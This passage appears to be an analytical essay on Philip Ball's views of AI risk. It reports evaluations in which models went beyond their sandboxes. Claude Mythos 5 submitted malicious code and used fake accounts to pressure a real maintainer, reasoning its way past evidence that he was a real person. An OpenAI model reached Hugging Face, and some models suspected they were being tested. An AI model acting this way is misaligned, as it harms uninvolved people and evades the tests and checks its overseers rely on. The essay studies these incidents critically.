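- announce the plan and let the owner stop it: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

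The machine does best by leaving the switch working and letting the owner decide, so nobody has to add a separate rule about obedience.

The result depends on how unsure the machine is and how reliably the owner answers. Suppose the machine is 95 per cent sure that the owner wants the space, and believes that the owner gives the wrong answer one time in five. Throwing the letters out at once is now worth 8.5 points on average and asking first only 7.4, so the machine does better to go ahead. That may be what we want if it is right about the owner, but if it is overconfident, it may destroy letters the owner wanted to keep.

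Ball was not sure that Russell's principles would work. He pointed out that Russell meant them to recall Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and that most of the stories in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) show how the laws could go wrong. He also brings up Asimov in *The Book of Minds*, and writes there that science fiction is full of AI "not doing what we want it to", according to a quotation readers have posted on Goodreads. The comparison is loose, because Asimov's laws are fixed commands about how to behave, which Russell wants to avoid giving a machine. Ball does not say which of the three principles would fail, or how.

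In Rahwan's example, once the machine's campaign has persuaded people to delay having children, many of them really do want IVF, and they show it by paying for it. A machine that learns what people want from their behaviour, and can also change their behaviour, might end up satisfying preferences it created. Russell's three principles, as Ball lists them, do not settle whether the earlier or the later preferences should count.

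Ball recommended that we keep trying to understand "the mind of the machine". He favoured a proposal by Rahwan and others to study AI with the methods of the behavioural sciences, as researchers study animals. He ended the essay by saying that people and machines will have to live together and had better get to know each other, and he makes almost the same remark about machines in the book.

### A model that gave the right answer and attacked anyway

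In 2026 researchers studied an AI system in much this way after something had gone wrong. That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

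The model had a legitimate and quite narrow task, and nobody had given it a hostile goal, but it used a stranger's project to complete the task. Ball had cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we want tools from AI rather than artificial people. In this case, however, having a narrow task did not restrict the model to narrow methods.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. They started just before the model submitted its code, and edited the summary of earlier work that it would resume from. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it questions about the maintainer. After about four additions, it answered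 more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet when it continued with the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though for some the gap depended on how the researchers worded the question.

This is roughly what one would expect from the reply to Ball. The model could describe what would harm the maintainer, but that did not protect the maintainer. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. This prohibition had far more effect than the facts that would have led a considerate person to stop without being told.

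But the incident does not clearly show a machine that knows and doesn't care, because Mythos 5 often stated, both originally and in the replays, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Its reasons were poor. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant could have left the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the convenient conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours finishing the task, though they had no access to the details of the training.

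Pinker found it absurd that a brilliant machine would make elementary mistakes about people. Mythos 5 made these mistakes more often than less capable models from the same company. Bostrom's paperclip machine has the wrong goal but an accurate view of the world, whereas Mythos 5's goal seems to have distorted its beliefs. Greater intelligence may not fix this, since a more intelligent system can also find more convincing excuses.

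The incident is also relevant to the premise that Ball passed over, that nobody would give an AI power without testing it. AISI's testing did reveal the behaviour, and the institute has since tightened its security and monitoring. But the test itself put outsiders at risk, and the results of such tests are becoming harder to interpret. In a further 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent, and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, never did. The two newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

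OpenAI's models got worse with each version, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are also hard to interpret, because GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, and Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

None of these models was following Russell's principles, so the incident does not refute them. But it suggests that the principles could fail if a machine's beliefs stop following the evidence, because uncertainty would then no longer make it defer to people. A machine that was unsure whether the maintainer was a real person, and that cared about the answer, should have stopped to ask. Mythos 5 had good reason to be unsure, but it often resolved the doubt in favour of its task. The household machine could likewise reason its way from 70 to 95 per cent confidence without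 learning anything new about the letters.

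## Ball's case against the extinction warnings of 2026, and how his view changed

Ball's 2026 essays on extinction are more about the people who warn of AI than about the machines. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* (Fortune, 2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable".

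Ball responded in The New World on 14 September with *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) and in Prospect on 7 October with *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The headlines, which editors may have written, are harsher than the essays. Ball believes Coxon was "truly worried" and Hubinger acted in good faith, and he thinks AI's dangers "require urgent legislation". But he complains that the warners gave poor reasons and that journalists and politicians hardly questioned them.

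### The 10 per cent

Ball writes that Hubinger's number "seems plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work", and that no one seemed curious about where it came from. Some people were curious, including the software engineer Jake Gold (2026). On the day Ball's first essay appeared, Gold argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that stating a probability implies expertise. He pointed out that nobody has seen AI cause an extinction and that no field has a record of predicting one.

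Hinton conceded much of this in the *Newsnight* interview. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese news report of the interview, he said that nobody knows how to make a reasonable estimate, but that it would be silly to say 1 per cent. These remarks don't fit together well, because if nobody can estimate the risk, Hinton has no grounds for ruling out 1 per cent.

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of many houses and fires. For a one-off event, a probability can only express someone's confidence. It still means something, but other people have little reason to adopt it unless the forecaster has a good record on similar questions or explains how they reached it. Hubinger gives no such explanation in the posts quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

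Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company builds a superintelligence within ten years, a 50 per cent chance that such a machine would be misaligned, and a 40 per cent chance that a misaligned one would kill everyone. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 per cent. Someone else might answer 20, 10 and 5 per cent, which gives 0.1 per cent. The results differ a hundredfold, though none of these estimates is obviously absurd.

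Ball is therefore right to ask where Hubinger's 10 per cent came from. But anyone who treats the risk as negligible also needs reasons for a low estimate, and the lack of a basis for Hubinger's figure is not such a reason. Ball gives no number himself, but he calls the warnings "apocalyptic fantasies", a stronger conclusion than his point about probabilities can support.

Hinton has since said he wasn't making a prediction. 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave to the Guardian, reports that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10 per cent chance of overturning. This is true, but people get into cars every day because the real chance is far lower, so it matters a great deal how far below 10 per cent the risk from AI might be.

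It matters less if the question is only whether to study the danger. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. That is a good reason to pay for research, but a weaker reason for any particular law, because someone still has to show that the law would lower the risk.

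Ball also complains that the people giving these warnings offer no convincing story of how extinction would happen. When CNN asked Coxon for one, he pointed out that an OpenAI model had broken into an outside company's systems that summer. Ball responded, "That's all you've got?" and added that he could have made up the story himself, with no inside knowledge.

This is a fair response to a weak answer on television, but there are better answers. Ball himself mentions the books by Bostrom and by Yudkowsky and Soares, which set out the argument at length. Hinton gave a short version that September, saying that even with no bad actor involved, AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). This argument, known as instrumental convergence, deserves an answer whether or not Coxon explained it well.

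Gowers, who was not replying to Ball, describes a similar problem in his own earlier thinking. He used to dismiss extinction risk with what he now calls "layer-1 arguments", the ones people think of when they first consider the subject. Others had replied to these long ago, but he hadn't looked at the replies. He does not claim the replies succeed, and says he is far too uncertain to recommend a position. He only asks people who dismiss the risk to find out what the replies are and answer them.

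### Whether insiders know best

Ball thinks building AI gives nobody special authority on its future. US senator Bernie Sanders told *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were worried, and cited Hinton. Ball replies that cognitive scientists despair at some of what Hinton says about consciousness in machines.

His comparison with Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, is more useful. Hassabis, who also has a Nobel prize, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, and Ball says this dumbfounds people who develop drugs. Knowing how to build a tool is different from knowing what will happen when people apply it to human biology. Similarly, whether AI could wipe out humanity depends on biology, computer security and politics as well as AI.

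Drug developers can correct Hassabis because they have spent years learning why drugs fail, but no group has comparable experience of AI catastrophes. So discounting the people who build AI doesn't leave us with a better-informed group that thinks the risk is lower.

Insiders can also report what is happening now. In the same exchange, Hubinger wrote of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". As the head of alignment science, he is in a good position to know whether that is true. Coxon wrote that senior people who sound measured in the media express fear in private, which an outsider could not easily have discovered. In Prospect, Ball calls the two men "mere foot soldiers". That may fit Coxon, but it understates Hubinger's seniority and makes his admission seem less important than it is.

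In the September essay, Ball suggests that alarm "might even become a kind of salesmanship", because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. The line under the headline is less cautious, stating that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, but an editor may have written it.

That could explain why a company tolerates such warnings. In November, Kennedy (2026) noted in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Anthropic's new investors couldn't complain that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hadn't warned them. They had bought the shares anyway. But it is a poor explanation of what Coxon did, since he said he was leaving the industry altogether. It doesn't fit Hubinger well either, because he admitted that his employer lacked a plan when it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

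People in the industry have reasons to play down the risk too. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sells the hardware that AI runs on and would lose money if governments slowed AI down. He rejected Hinton's number in September, and according to 字母榜 he said it had no basis in science or research. His objection is nearly the same as Ball's, and his financial interest doesn't make it weaker. We have to judge both his objection and Hubinger's claim by the reasons for them.

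### Who set the terms of debate

In Prospect, Ball writes that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He thinks AI companies have exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and a shortage of people able to criticise what technologists say. The companies present their leaders as geniuses whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and technical progress as close to a law of nature. On this account, the warnings make the companies look as impressive as the promises do, because both present AI as the product of "special genius".

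Ball draws on the linguist Emily Bender, who has criticised "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The organisers of a summer research project needed a label for a mixed group of problems in their grant proposal, and people now use it for protein prediction, chess programs, face matching and chatbots. This warning is useful because politicians who hear that "AI" has solved a problem in biology may credit a chatbot with the work of a very different system.

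But Hubinger's claim is about a future machine with certain abilities, and what we call that machine doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

The history in Ball's essay also suggests that the industry didn't invent the warnings. He names Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Yudkowsky and Soares as earlier sources. I. J. Good was writing in 1965, decades before any of today's AI companies existed. The companies gave these ideas a bigger audience and perhaps made use of them, but outsiders developed most of the argument.

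Some people who don't work in the industry have also become more worried. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. His decision is hard to explain as marketing. Ball could correctly reply that a mathematician is no more an expert on extinction than an AI engineer is, and Gowers says as much about himself.

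### The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face

The episode that Coxon mentioned on CNN is also Ball's main example of companies avoiding responsibility. OpenAI was testing a model in an environment that should have been sealed, and the model got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Many journalists reported that the model had "gone rogue", which Ball compares to describing "some silicon serial killer".

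OpenAI commissioned an independent report on the episode. Ball objects that it describes AI agents as if they were staff, carrying out "workstreams" and acting as "coordinators" and "recruiters". He quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who notes that nobody describes the companies themselves as the investigators in charge, with norms and ethics to follow. He also complains that Amodei spoke of AI agents as though they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus.

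Ball takes his account from Melanie Mitchell, who points out that engineers had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model with a route to the internet. Ball adds that the model "was not out of control", because its operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention".

The Associated Press confirms the outline, reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Ball discusses only OpenAI. Anthropic's similar failure strengthens his complaint about poor security, but also makes the problem harder to dismiss as one team's carelessness.

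Human negligence counts against reading the episode as a small-scale version of the final catastrophe. Step 3 of the extinction argument predicts that an AI will resist being switched off, but people could have switched this model off, so the episode does not show that it could resist.

Negligence is also part of the risk. Ball writes that the model acted "in defiance of instructions from the engineers who made it". If so, the model did something its makers had told it not to do, and they weren't watching. People don't always pay attention, so control that depends on their attention will sometimes fail. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators had disabled safety systems for a test, which made them and their superiors more to blame but didn't make the reactor any safer.

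The episode also counts against Pinker's premise about testing, because OpenAI was testing its model and the mistakes were in the test. With today's models, a company can learn from such a mistake and tighten its security, as both companies did. Bostrom worries about a machine so capable that the first serious mistake leaves no chance to correct it.

Ball's argument about responsibility is stronger. If a model "went rogue", there is nobody to fine and nothing to inspect, whereas a law can require a company to secure its test environments. But some of the people who sound the alarm also blame the companies. Coxon's post blamed both by name, and Stanciuc reports his view that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such capabilities.

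### Whether the alarm is a distraction

Ball thinks fraud, AI-generated sexual images of children, breaches of artists' copyright, and deepfakes that undermine democracy deserve more attention. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who thinks claims about existential threats may create a "smokescreen" for such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

Other writers reacted to the same news that day. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, agreed with Ball, though her examples were data centres and AI weapons. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, concluded that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively.

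Evidence could support or refute the distraction argument. For example, one could check whether legislators spent less time on AI fraud in the months after Coxon resigned. Ball gives no such evidence, and Stilgoe says only that the distraction may happen. Even if extinction warnings do draw attention away from other problems, the danger they describe could still be real.

How much the two concerns compete depends on the law. Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. That bill would do little for an illustrator whose work a company has copied, and it could take time away from a copyright bill. A duty to secure test environments and report failures would help with both concerns. It would protect companies like Hugging Face now and give people practice for containing more capable models later.

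### Designer viruses

Ball does take some severe dangers seriously. In *AI is designing viruses*, a column for The New World earlier in 2026, he discussed a Stanford University team that had used AI to design the genomes of new viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers made about 300 of the viruses and inserted them into *E. coli*. Sixteen worked, and together they killed antibiotic-resistant strains of the bacterium. The work could lead to valuable treatments, and the team had excluded genetic sequences from viruses known to infect people or plants.

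Ball nevertheless thought it right to worry. In 2002 a US team had assembled the polio virus genome from DNA fragments ordered by post, which showed that anyone with the genetic information might not need the virus itself. He also did not want to exaggerate the danger, since an attacker could far more easily make an existing germ such as anthrax more virulent than invent a new one. Two researchers at Johns Hopkins University had warned that the governance needed to keep this work safe doesn't yet exist, and Ball ended by writing that this "had better change, and urgently".

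The easier route later worried Anthropic. Kaelber reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that the company disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. He adds that this fuelled the debate over whether to slow AI down.

Ball calls for rules on viruses without first asking for a calculated probability. He has better evidence here than Coxon gave CNN, because the Stanford viruses exist and the polio experiment showed part of the route to a weapon. In his column a person supplies the harmful goal, whereas in Bostrom's argument the machine does, but the two dangers overlap. 凤凰网 reports that Hinton's examples of how AI might kill everyone include AI developing a lethal virus. If Ball is right that a person could use AI to make such a virus, a machine with a reason to remove people might be able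 to make one too. To accept the danger from people but call the danger from machines a fantasy, he would have to rely on his doubts about the machine's goals, not its abilities.

### From 2021 to 2026

In his 2021 Prospect essay, Ball discounted warnings from Hawking and Elon Musk because neither was an AI expert. He treated the views of Stuart Russell, an AI expert, with much more respect. In 2024, while interviewing Shannon Vallor for Nautilus, he said that apocalyptic claims had received "far too much airtime". By 2026 he was discounting warnings from Hinton, whose expertise in AI is undisputed.

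Ball seems to have changed whom he is willing to trust. In 2021 he treated a lack of expertise as a reason not to listen to someone, but in 2026 he did not count expertise in a speaker's favor. He could answer that expertise was never enough by itself, and that he listened to Russell because of his arguments. That answer has some merit, since Russell had given a series of lectures with a diagnosis and a proposed remedy, while Coxon and Hubinger had written posts on X.

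Ball's way of arguing has changed more clearly. In 2021 he discussed the paperclip machine, asked what superintelligence would mean and examined Russell's three principles. In 2026 he mostly asks who is making the claims, why people believe them and who benefits. He mentions the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describing it as their "terrified (and some say terrifying) view", but doesn't examine its reasoning. This is partly because he was writing about a media panic, not reviewing a theory. Even so, the 2026 essays add little to his earlier case against the four steps.

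His tone is also sharper, though not entirely new. In 2026 he called claims of doom and utopia "hyperventilating", a word he had already used in the Vallor interview for headlines about both.

Ball's priorities have hardly changed. In 2021 he already thought less capable machines were a more immediate danger than superintelligence. His concerns in 2026 about fraud, deepfakes and copyright reflect what image generators and chatbots have made easy since then.

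Ball's view of extinction itself did not clearly change either. He gave no probability in either year, and did not argue that a superintelligence was impossible. Hinton, by contrast, told *Newsnight* that he used to think such a catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. Ball wrote about several AI advances in his columns that year, but he has not said what a machine would have to do to make him more worried about extinction.
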